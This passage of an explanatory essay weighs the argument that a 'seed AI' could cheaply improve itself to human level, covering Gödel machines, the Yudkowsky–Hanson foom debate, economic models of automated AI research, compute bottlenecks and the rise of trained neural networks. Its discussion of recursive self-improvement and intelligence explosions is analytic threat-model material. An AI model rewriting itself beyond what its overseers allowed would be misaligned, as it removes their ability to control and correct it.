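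Yampolskiy objects that a program would need all its memory to model itself, leaving no room for the results, and that any extra memory would become part of what it had to model. This may rule out a complete simulation of everything the program does. But to improve itself, the program needs only a copy of its code, which may take up a small part of its memory, and it can test a changed version on a separate computer.

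Living cells show that a system can get past von Neumann's barrier without being intelligent. Some descendants of early single-celled life are far more complex than their ancestors, but they became so through mutation and selection over billions of years, without any cell designing a better one. The critical size for producing more complex descendants may therefore be quite low, but a seed AI must produce them quickly and on purpose, which takes much more ability.

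Yampolskiy also suggests that a program may never be intelligent enough to understand itself. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and the intelligence needed to understand a system may grow faster than the system's own intelligence. A program that began by understanding all its code could lose that ability as it improved. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. This is a serious possibility, but it matters less for a program with well-separated parts. No single programmer understands every line of a large operating system, but people still improve it piece by piece.

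### Improvement by proof

The circularity disappears if a program can improve itself without understanding. The clearest design for such a program is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine has two parts. One works on the machine's tasks. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function, a formula that scores how well things go. It looks for a proof that replacing some of the code now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving it alone. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the change. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

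Schmidhuber proved that any such change is optimal in a particular sense. Before the machine changes its code, it must prove that changing now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, which might turn up a better change later. So the machine doesn't accept a small improvement that would take away its chance of a larger one, provided that the axioms are true and the utility function measures what its makers want.

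The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change anything. Some improvements can't be proved from the axioms, so the machine will never make them. Others have proofs too long to find. With 30 different symbols, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ possible strings of 100 symbols, and a computer checking a trillion a second would need around 10¹²⁸ years to try them all. A cleverer search would skip most of these, but a proof about the behaviour of a large program could easily run to millions of symbols. Yampolskiy classes the Gödel machine among the brute-force methods of self-improvement, which he says are not computationally feasible in practice.

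Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, causes another difficulty. As Yampolskiy explains, a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. A machine may therefore be unable to prove that an equally powerful replacement for its proof searcher is reliable.

In principle, the Gödel machine makes premise 3 true, because its proof search needs no intelligence and its code could be quite short. In practice, the design replaces human labour with an impossible amount of computing. Writing the axioms could also take a great deal of work, because they must describe the machine's environment precisely enough to prove things about it. This is easy for chess, but nobody knows how to do it for an office, where a useful change might depend on how an angry customer will react. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later system, avoids the problem by testing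 its changes instead of proving that they help.

### Yampolskiy's Catch 22

Yampolskiy reports an even more pessimistic version of the circle, which he attributes to a later work of Hall's. On this view, a program would need greater than human ability to "get the ball rolling", which Yampolskiy calls a kind of "Catch 22". A seed AI would then be useless for reaching human level, because it could start improving itself only after somebody had passed that level by other means.

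Yampolskiy says that nobody knows the minimum intelligence required, and guesses that it is about human level, though he doesn't exclude a lower one. He also considers a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, but the same reasoning would show that nobody can learn anything. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself so that it can. The rewriting was part of solving the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. Similarly, someone who can't speak French today may be able to after two years of lessons, but it would be odd to say that she could speak it all along.

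People have not managed to redesign their own intelligence, which is a better reason to think that human ability may not be enough for self-improvement. Yampolskiy compares DNA to source code and points out that we can read our own DNA but still don't understand how it produces intelligence, let alone how to improve it.

A program can be made easier to improve than a human brain. DNA did not evolve to be readable, and testing a change to a human brain could take twenty years. Programmers can write a seed in a readable language, explain what each part is for, and let the program test a changed copy within minutes. Eurisko, which was far below human level, could make sensible changes to the parts of its code that people had prepared in this way, but almost none to the rest. Whether a program can begin improving itself therefore depends on both its intelligence and how much work people put into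 making it understandable. That work may let a less capable program begin, but it also adds to the cost of the seed.

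## Whether each improvement pays for the next

Premise 4 is that the program's improvements compound enough that people don't have to do the rest of the work. A program above the starting threshold already saves people some work, but it may soon stop finding improvements. The total amount of work it saves depends on how much each improvement helps it make further ones.

Yudkowsky first modelled these returns in "Singularity Analysis", his 1998 reply to Max More. The model relates a program's intelligence to its power (the computing available to it) and its efficiency (how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power). Power hardly changes in the short run, because computers take months or years to become much faster. But a more intelligent program can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent on the same machine.

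Suppose the receipt program finds a faster way to look up old records. It can use the time it saves to look for more improvements. If the gains shrink until they stop, the program has reached what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the program has passed the "Transcend Point" and can keep improving without help.

He thought a program might get past some bottlenecks by brute force, since running each search ten times as long has roughly the same effect as ten times the computing power. This might not work if the fault lay in the program's architecture. He also admitted that a program might stall at exactly the human level, since all people have roughly the same intelligence, which could reflect a limit on all minds. But people don't wire their own brains, he argued, so our level is no guide to where a program that redesigns itself would stop. If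 one did stall there, he expected more computing power to get it past that level within ten years.

### What a series of shrinking gains is worth

The essay gives no figures, but a simple series shows how the model works. If each gain makes possible another that is 0.8 times as large, a first gain of 100 leads to gains of 80, 64, 51 and so on, and the total approaches 500. If each gain is instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the gains are 100, 120, 144 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

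Each gain can be measured by the person-years people would have needed to make the same improvement. In the earlier example, programming a mind by hand would take 10,000 person-years and the seed takes 1,000, which leaves 9,000 person-years' worth of improvement to make. At a ratio of 0.8, every 100 person-years of human work leads the program to add another 400 person-years' worth of improvement before it stops. People have to do this 18 times, for a total of 1,800 person-years of work. At a ratio of 1.2, they do 100 person-years of work once, and the total improvement passes 9,000 with the seventeenth gain.

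| Size of each gain relative to the last | Human work after the seed (person-years) | Total human work (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the program adds nothing) | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| 0.8 | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| 0.95 | 450 | 1,450 |
| 1.2 | 100 | 1,100 |

These totals leave out supervision. Most of the saving comes well before the ratio reaches 1. Raising the ratio from 0 to 0.8 saves 7,200 person-years, and raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 saves only another 1,700. A seed AI can therefore be cheap to build without a ratio above 1, which an intelligence explosion needs at least for a while. The table assumes a constant ratio, which is unlikely if the program finds the easiest improvements first.

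### Hanson asks for the evidence

Yudkowsky (1998) posted extracts from the essay to a mailing list on 7 September, under the title *Human AI to superhuman*. Robin Hanson asked what the growth estimates were based on, if not analogy with other cases of growing intelligence.

Hanson himself drew such an analogy, to human society, which has been improving its own abilities for a very long time. He concluded that people try the easy, large improvements first, so later ones are harder to find even though people have become more capable. Parts of the economy improve together, not in isolation. Large, easy gains are rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. Hanson said that attempts to write AI programs had taught similar lessons, and asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of easy, large improvements.

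Yudkowsky replied the next day that his basis was, in effect, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He argued that analogies would mislead because nature contained no intelligence that improved itself. He expected "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain is either large enough to sustain the process or not. He thought slow, steady progress would come only from human help or additional computing power. He saw the same pattern in the history of AI, with a few big successes, such as neural networks and Eurisko, among many failures.

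This is a weak basis for a growth estimate. Nobody had built the design, and a designer's expectations are poor evidence of how an untested program will behave. The argument that progress must be either very fast or stuck also depends on the ratio between gains staying well away from 1. The ratio could start slightly above 1 and fall slowly as the easy improvements run out, which would produce a long period of fairly ordinary growth.

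Yudkowsky also fully expected a long period in which people would add computers and "fiddle continuously with the code" before the breakthrough. This concession matters more for cost than for speed because the fiddling is human labour. He didn't estimate how much of it there would be.

### Many small insights or a few large ones

Ten years later the two men argued about this again at much greater length. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected their blog posts from late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.)

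Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. The company plans to keep the best tools to itself until its costs are low enough to let it take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then described the closest real case he knew.

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext, email, video conferencing and the mouse to a thousand computer professionals, most of whom had never seen a mouse before. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools didn't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

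Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought a good tool needs a few key ideas and also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He took a similar view of knowledge, defending Cyc and finding it plausible that AI researchers overrate architecture and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

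Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to a lack of recursivity, his term for how quickly the output of a process feeds back into its resources or structure. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. A program that redesigned its own way of thinking would be changing the part that makes the improvements. He therefore put more weight on a few insights into architecture, and thought it much better to understand how general principles produce specific knowledge than to give a program a long list of facts.

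Engelbart's case is good evidence that useful tools may do little to speed up their own improvement. It is weaker evidence about a seed AI, because a mouse or an email program does only a small part of the work of inventing the next tool, while a seed AI is supposed to do most of it. But Yudkowsky had no example of a program doing that work, and the forty years spent on Cyc are not encouraging for Hanson's side.

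If Hanson was right about small insights, both routes to human-level AI become more expensive, because people programming a mind by hand would need the same insights. A seed might even gain an advantage, since small improvements are the kind a limited program is most likely to find. Whether it does depends on where the insights come from. The receipt program can discover by itself that one of its searches is slow, but its code doesn't show that accountants want hotel bills split into rooms and meals, so an accountant has to tell it.

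If Yudkowsky was right, a project needs fewer ideas, but a program below the Transcend Point may be unable to find them, so people have to. Finding them might take only a few person-years of work, but nobody could say in advance which work would produce them or how long the project would have to wait.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question in economic terms. A system can use the results of its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better methods, all of which let it do more thinking, and the question is how large the returns on this reinvestment are. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the key claim, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that among systems of a certain kind, a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems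 they can design.

Yudkowsky's illustration was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to is called k. As the team pulled out a control rod in steps, the neutron level rose after each step and then steadied. When k reached 1.0006, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

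The levelling off follows the same arithmetic as the series with a ratio of 0.8. A pile with a k of 0.8 multiplies the neutrons from any outside source by five. In a seed AI project with a ratio below 1, the programmers' improvements correspond to the neutrons from the outside source.

The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each step takes. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile were delayed, and the multiplication factor k would have been below 1 without them. If k had reached 1.0006 from the prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For a seed AI, the equivalent delay is the time needed to make, test and start using a change.

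The paper describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that reinvestment is nearly worthless. For example, if improvement grows with the logarithm of the work put in, a million units of work might produce 6 units of improvement. Adding those 6 units to the original million and starting again produces 6.000003. In a "combustion", returns stay close to the level needed for steady growth, as they have in the world economy, and AI gradually speeds that growth up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "explosion", the ratio is well above 1 and the delays are short.

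His evidence for the explosion came from the evolution of the brain. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later gains in ability didn't seem to need exponentially more selection than earlier ones. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a more careful version led to about the same conclusion. He added that people had never been able to use their inventions to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could.

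Even if the comparison is sound, it suggests only how much design work a gain in intelligence takes. Cleverer hominids didn't design the next generation's brains, so the comparison can't show how much design work such a gain makes possible.

The abstract also lists the record of chess programs as disputed evidence. These programs get better on faster computers, but each equal gain in rating takes another doubling of speed, which looks like diminishing returns. This is partly because of the rating scale. A player who leads by 400 rating points should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, wherever the two are on the scale. Equal gains in rating therefore multiply the odds of winning by the same factor, and the returns look much larger if skill is measured by those odds. Nobody has an agreed scale for general intelligence, so any claim that its returns are shrinking has the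 same ambiguity. Chess programs also don't show whether each improvement helps produce the next, since a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs.

### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how much a fixed set of computers can do with it, and let E be the amount of research work. Then

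rate of change of A = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the two exponents. λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way, so it is normally at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

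There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that sustaining the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took substantially more research effort over time. This supports the first of Hanson's lessons from 1998.

A growing research force can make up for this, and AI might supply one. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Then E grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

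This r plays a similar part to the ratio in the series, but it is a different number. When r is below 1, progress slows in percentage terms but never stops, whereas a series with a ratio of 0.8 does stop. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, for example, r is 0.5. If the first doubling of A then takes 4.5 months, a hundredfold improvement takes about eight years, compared with two and a half years if the doublings kept coming at the same rate. Because people do none of the research in either case, a low r makes a fully automated project slower without adding human research labour, although somebody has to supervise it for longer.

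### Estimates of the returns

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, published by the research institute Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of papers in three areas of AI with growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by reward) extended well below 1, to 0.73 for one and 0.38 for the other.

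Chan and colleagues average the three areas and take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

There are reasons to doubt this forecast. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, but Ord's explanation of λ implies that the speed should less than double. Perhaps some of the progress attributed to researchers came from something else that grew in the same years, most likely computing. Chan and colleagues say that the rapid growth in computing would make the estimates of r too high.

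Other errors could make the estimated returns too low. Counting papers on language models leaves out research in other fields that contributed ideas. For example, one component of modern language models owes much to work on computer vision. If research in those fields grew more slowly than research on language models, total effort grew less than the count of papers did, and the returns were higher than estimated.

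The delays also matter. By the ninth doubling in the forecast, A is doubling in about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Under this equation, progress heads towards infinity at a fixed date when r is above 1. Ord shows that this can happen only if the "generation time", the time for one trip around the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, growth may still be very fast. Chan and colleagues suggest that repeated improvements to a model after its main training might avoid some of the delay, though they say it isn't clear how far this could go.

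An earlier survey of the evidence, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), was just as cautious. It drew on a study of research into ordinary software and concluded that the returns might be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence wasn't conclusive.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and automating the researchers doesn't provide more computers. Similarly, if a bakery hires more bakers but can't buy another oven, the bakers may waste fewer batches, but the oven still limits how many loaves they can bake.

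Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for this. They estimated that leading AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing. In a simple model where extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of computing, a two-thirds share means dividing every estimate of r by three. All the central estimates then fall below 1, to between about 0.4 and 0.6.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between computing and staff from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, that suggests that computing and thinking can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can largely replace the other and 0 when extra thinking is useless without extra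 computing for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's first model counted raw computing and gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second counted experiments close to the size of the largest current models and gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The results differ because computing became much cheaper while the largest models grew so much that a single full-sized experiment became more expensive. Under the first estimate, an explosion driven by software alone looks possible. Under the second, it would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

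Their data can't settle which model is right. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption is especially damaging to the second model because it implies that the number of full-sized experiments never changed.

Some evidence suggests that large experiments are hard to avoid. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported that the new algorithms that help large models most also need the most computing to discover and check. But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and better prediction methods might make many large ones unnecessary.

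Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers the further reply that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms improve full-scale training by the same proportion, so a company can run no more full-sized experiments than before. That answer is good for a company that always trains the largest model it can afford, but less convincing for a project whose only goal is human-level AI, because better algorithms may reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed goal.

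Even a strict bottleneck might leave room for a large speed-up. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, worked through one version of the economists' formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* By this formula, with computing held fixed, an unlimited supply of extremely intelligent AIs would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. In the comments on the post, Davidson agreed with a critic that even this limit might be too strict, because the ratio of researchers to computing had changed enormously over the years without either becoming an absolute limit. He thought the criticism was weaker if research needs experiments close to full size.

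The compute objection is serious for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but it is much weaker against premise 4, which is about labour. A project that has to wait for experiments, or buy more computers to run them, spends time and money but doesn't necessarily need more programmers.

### The work that only people can do

All these estimates of r assume that AI has already fully replaced human researchers. By then, people have done nearly all the work that a seed AI was meant to reduce. High returns after that point would support Good's intelligence explosion, but they can't show that starting with a less capable program would have saved much of the labour needed to get there.

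*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the earlier stage, when some research tasks still need people. In this model, better software lets each computer do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another.

The second effect matters far more for human labour. Suppose only people can do 40% of the tasks, such as choosing what to work on and judging whether a result is good. Software that is a hundred times as efficient can finish the other 60% very quickly, but people still have to do the 40%. If the software instead becomes capable enough to halve that share, it also halves the human labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of human labour among the possible bottlenecks, alongside several kinds of computing.

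This changes how Yudkowsky's 1998 model applies to cost. Efficiency gains drive the model's loop, so a program could repeat it many times, getting faster each time, and still need people for the same tasks.

### A seed that stops halfway

A program can also save labour if it permanently stops improving itself well below human level. Suppose people spend 1,000 person-years writing the seed, and it then makes improvements that would have taken them another 5,000. After that it contributes nothing, and people finish the remaining 4,000 person-years of work by hand. With 500 person-years of supervision, the project takes 5,500 person-years, compared with 10,000 for programming everything by hand.

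This works only if people can continue from where the program stopped. Programmers can easily add to code they understand, but a program that has rewritten itself many times may be as hard to follow as the evolved circuits Leitl described. If people need half a person-year to understand each person-year's worth of the program's improvements, the total rises to 8,000. If they need a full person-year, it reaches 10,500, and the seed has required more labour than it saved.

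The seed might also stall at a design that is good at improving small parts of itself but can't reach human level, however much people add to it. They would then have to start again by hand, having lost the 1,500 person-years they spent writing and supervising the seed. Being able to build on the stalled design would save 4,500 person-years in this example, so the seed is worth trying if the chance of that is better than one in four.

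## How machine learning changed the comparison

Premise 5 is that no route to human-level AI is cheaper than writing a seed. The original argument compared a seed with hand programming and with evolution, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 come from a fourth route. People write a program that trains a large neural network, and the network learns its abilities from examples.

### How training replaces written rules

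A neural network turns one set of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they determine what it does. Programmers choose the network's layout and a measure of error. A training program then adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to make the error smaller.

The smallest possible example has one weight. Suppose a network predicts the price of an order by multiplying the number of coffees by its weight, which starts at 1. For two coffees it predicts $2, but the true price is $6. If the error is the square of the difference, it is 16. The training program works out the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error changes as the weight changes, and then applies one rule:

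new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

Here the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8 and the prediction to $3.60, and the error falls to 5.76. The next adjustment brings the weight to 2.28, and after several more it settles at 3, without anyone having written a rule that a coffee costs $3.

A large language model works the same way with billions of weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and its error is large if it gave the actual next word a low probability. Suppose a story says that someone led a horse into a barn while its head was still wet, and then "dried the horse". After "dried the", a network that gave "horse" a high probability has a smaller error than one that favoured "barn". Over many such passages, the adjustments favour weights that distinguish things that have heads from things that don't,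 a distinction Cyc's staff had to write down.

By a common rule of thumb, training a network takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A network with 100 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's estimate for replaying evolution was more than 10¹⁶ times as large.

Training needs so much less than evolution partly because the slopes give a useful direction for every weight at once, whereas evolution is blind. The contrast in premise 2 was between a blind process and a designer that understands what it changes. Training is neither, because it has a direction to follow but nobody has to know what any of the weights is for. So a search can be far faster than evolution without the understanding that a seed AI was supposed to have.

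### A learner that did not redesign itself

One part of the seed argument has held up well. People don't have to write the content of a mind, because a program much simpler than the finished system can produce most of it. Anyone who argued in 1998 that a mind is too complicated to come out of a short program was wrong about at least a very wide range of mental work.

The other part, an AI that redesigns itself, has not happened. The routine that adjusts a network's weights during training normally stays as the programmers wrote it. By Good's definition this is ordinary learning, and it is much closer to Turing's child machine than to a seed AI. When the results were poor, people found the fault and designed a better network.

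*When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, describes this work. When Anthropic built the first Claude, from 2021 to 2023, people wrote code and documents on laptops, as they would at any other technology company. Chatbots began to help with short pieces of code only later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's institute, as saying it had "always been the case" that people outside the technology had to supply the ideas. He thought it more likely than not that, by the end of 2028, somebody could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so on its own. Even if he is right, the systems of 2026 depended on human research.

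This is strong evidence against premise 5, but it isn't a direct comparison, because there is no seed AI whose cost could be compared with a language model's. LessWrong's entry, last edited in 2021, says none was known to exist. A seed might still have been cheaper if somebody had known how to write one. The evidence shows that researchers found a way to train very capable systems before anyone found a way to write a seed, despite decades of interest in both.

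### The bill for computing and staff

Training moved much of the cost of building an AI from programmers' labor to computing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites estimates that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, leading models from OpenAI and Google, each cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The paper reports that the cost of training a leading model doubles every nine months.

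Suppose a training run cost $50 million in early 2023. Three years at that rate is four doublings, which gives $800 million in early 2026. That figure is an extrapolation, not a price that any company has published, though Kandpal and Raffel also cite a projection of billion-dollar runs in the near future. Training takes little labour, but it is no longer cheap. At the $190,000 per person-year in Omohundro's figures, $50 million would pay for about 260 person-years, roughly an eighth of the labour that went into Cyc, and $800 million would pay for about 4,200, more than twice what went into Cyc.

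These estimates count electricity and the hardware used for the run, adjusted for depreciation, but not failed experiments. They include wages for only a few models, calculated from public salary data and the number of contributors named in the technical report. Data centre costs are also hard to assign, because the same machines may train several models, run experiments and serve paying customers. Charging a whole data centre to one model would greatly overstate that model's cost.

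The labour is also substantial. If a thousand people work on a series of models for three years, they put in 3,000 person-years, which is Turing's estimate for programming a mind by hand. They achieve much more than Cyc's staff did with 2,000 person-years, but they also rely on decades of published research on neural networks, most of it done elsewhere. A field with 5,000 researchers working for twenty years (again an invented figure) would add 100,000 person-years.

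Whether to count that research as a cost of machine learning depends on when the project starts. A company starting now gets it for free, but someone choosing a route in 1998 would have had to wait for other people to do it and to make computers fast enough. Hand programming and seed AI would also have drawn on outside research, so it would be unfair to count the whole field's work as a cost of machine learning and none of it as a cost of the other two.

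### Text as work already done

Language models also depend on the labour of the people who wrote the books, articles, computer programs and forum posts they learn from, hardly any of whom were writing for the sake of AI. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch the training text of 64 models released from 2016 to 2024.

They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Both figures are deliberately low. At those rates, typing out the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. Their own paper would have taken about two hours to write at that speed, but they note in a footnote that it took considerably longer.

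Even so, the estimated cost of the text was at least ten times the cost of training for every model in the study. It was about 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3. Several recent models had training text worth more than $10 billion.

Under the same assumptions, $10 billion at $3.85 an hour pays for 2.6 billion hours of work, or 1.3 million person-years of 2,000 hours each. That is 650 times the labour that went into Cyc, even without counting time spent thinking about what to write. Premise 1 was right in the sense that the knowledge in a capable system took an enormous amount of human work, but people had already done that work for other reasons.

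The estimate could still overstate what a mind needs. Kandpal and Raffel counted words without regard to quality, so a page of advertising counts as much as a page of a textbook. Web text is also very repetitive, and language models learn inefficiently. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 146 million in twenty years, while $10 billion at these rates buys 4.7 trillion, about 32,000 times as many. If somebody had to pay for every word, a lot of research to find a method that needed fewer would be worthwhile.

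Nobody currently pays for most of the text used to train large models. Kandpal and Raffel argue that companies should, on grounds of fairness. Although they don't compare the costs of different routes to AI, their argument matters for that comparison because the saving from using free text depends partly on law and custom. They estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text again, and compared that with the yearly revenue of ten organisations that train large models. The cost was more than 10% of revenue for eight of the ten, and more than the entire revenue for three. Licences for existing text would presumably cost less, so these figures are a poor forecast of what companies might have to pay.

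Programs can also learn from experience they generate themselves. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Within days it was far stronger than any human player. It could learn this way because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas most office work has no such rules for judging the result. And although AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data, people had still written the rules, the network's layout and the training procedure.

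### People who mark the answers

When no rule can settle whether an answer is good, companies pay people to judge it. In a common method, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company then trains the network to give answers more like the preferred ones. Each project has to pay for new judgments, whereas the text on the web already exists.

A million comparisons at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or 42 person-years. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of roughly $1 to $50 an hour for labelling data of all kinds, so the comparisons would cost between $83,000 and $4.2 million, a small part of an $800 million project.

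The amount of human labour may not stay modest. Almost anyone can tell whether a summary of a news story makes sense, but judging a new proof or a tax opinion may take a specialist several hours. At four hours each, a million comparisons would take 2,000 person-years, as much as Cyc took. Companies can avoid some of this labour by using problems that a computer can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests. Training did not remove the rest, which belongs with V, the labour of supervising a seed AI in the original formula.

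### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make good use of growing computing power, above all search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods that build in what people know about a subject. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson was bitter because building in knowledge usually helped at first, and satisfied the researchers who did it, but later held progress back.

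This forecast has held up very well. The large language models that followed owe much of their ability to more computing and more text, and hand-built systems such as Cyc have achieved nothing comparable. But the lesson doesn't imply that clever design is worthless. People still had to find the better algorithms that have produced more capability per FLOP, and in narrow subjects such as chess, fairly small networks combined with search can still beat much larger language models.

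Language models are also an imperfect example of Sutton's lesson. Their designers didn't enter facts about horses and barns, but the training text is full of them. The method is general and would learn from any text, which supports Sutton, but it works so well because people had already written down most of what they know. AlphaGo Zero is a clearer example for Sutton than any language model.

Sutton's lesson counts against seed AI as well as hand programming. Yudkowsky's plan required people to understand intelligence well enough to design an orderly mind and explain each part of it to the program. If Sutton is right, that design was the expensive part, and researchers did better by leaving it out.

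### What Yudkowsky and Hanson got right

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. He didn't think this alone proved anything, but it annoyed him that people still presented them as a revolutionary idea. Collier notes in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that Yudkowsky was highly sceptical of neural networks for years and has since admitted that this was a mistake. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought this kind of network would go.

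He was not alone. Neural networks could do very little in 2008, and hardly anyone expected them to reach this level so soon. Colleagues at his institute have said that a seed AI was his leading guess before deep learning (training networks with many layers) took off. When no approach was working, it was reasonable to suppose that people would have to understand intelligence first, and that someone who understood it might well build a small, clean program that could improve itself. His colleagues were surprised that people built such capable systems while learning so little about intelligence.

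The same colleagues argue that the important conclusion was always that a sufficiently intelligent machine would far exceed human ability, not that people would build a seed AI. They think this conclusion still holds. They may be right, but their argument supports something like Good's claim, not the claim about cost. In 2006 the institute was asking for money to build a recursively self-improving AI, so the seed was then a practical plan as well as an illustration.

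Yudkowsky's best evidence from deep learning is AlphaGo Zero. He had told Hanson that a better architecture could count for more than a large stock of accumulated knowledge, and AlphaGo Zero, a simple program, surpassed centuries of human Go theory without using it. He concluded that reality had turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate, because such rapid gains didn't even require self-improvement. This supports him against Hanson but weakens the seed argument, since there is less reason to build in the ability to redesign if a program can improve that fast without it.

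Yudkowsky's forecast about speed has fared worse so far. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his prediction of a local jump in ability "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He said only that this was likely at some point in the development of AI, so it could still happen. But Collier points out that he once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that systems have spent years between the two. People have kept paying for each improvement during that time.

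*Contra Collier on IABIED* maintains that the book's argument that AI is dangerous doesn't need rapid self-improvement. In a comment on it, Collier agreed that some of her wording was inaccurate, but still thought the argument needed a sharp break between the first general AI and earlier systems. The dispute is about danger rather than cost, but it shows how far the case for worrying about AI has moved away from seed AI.

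In a 2008 exchange that he and Yudkowsky later published, Hanson discussed another route, brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Emulation would also have avoided writing the content of a mind, and Hanson expected it to come before other kinds of AI. The progress of language models makes that order look unlikely.

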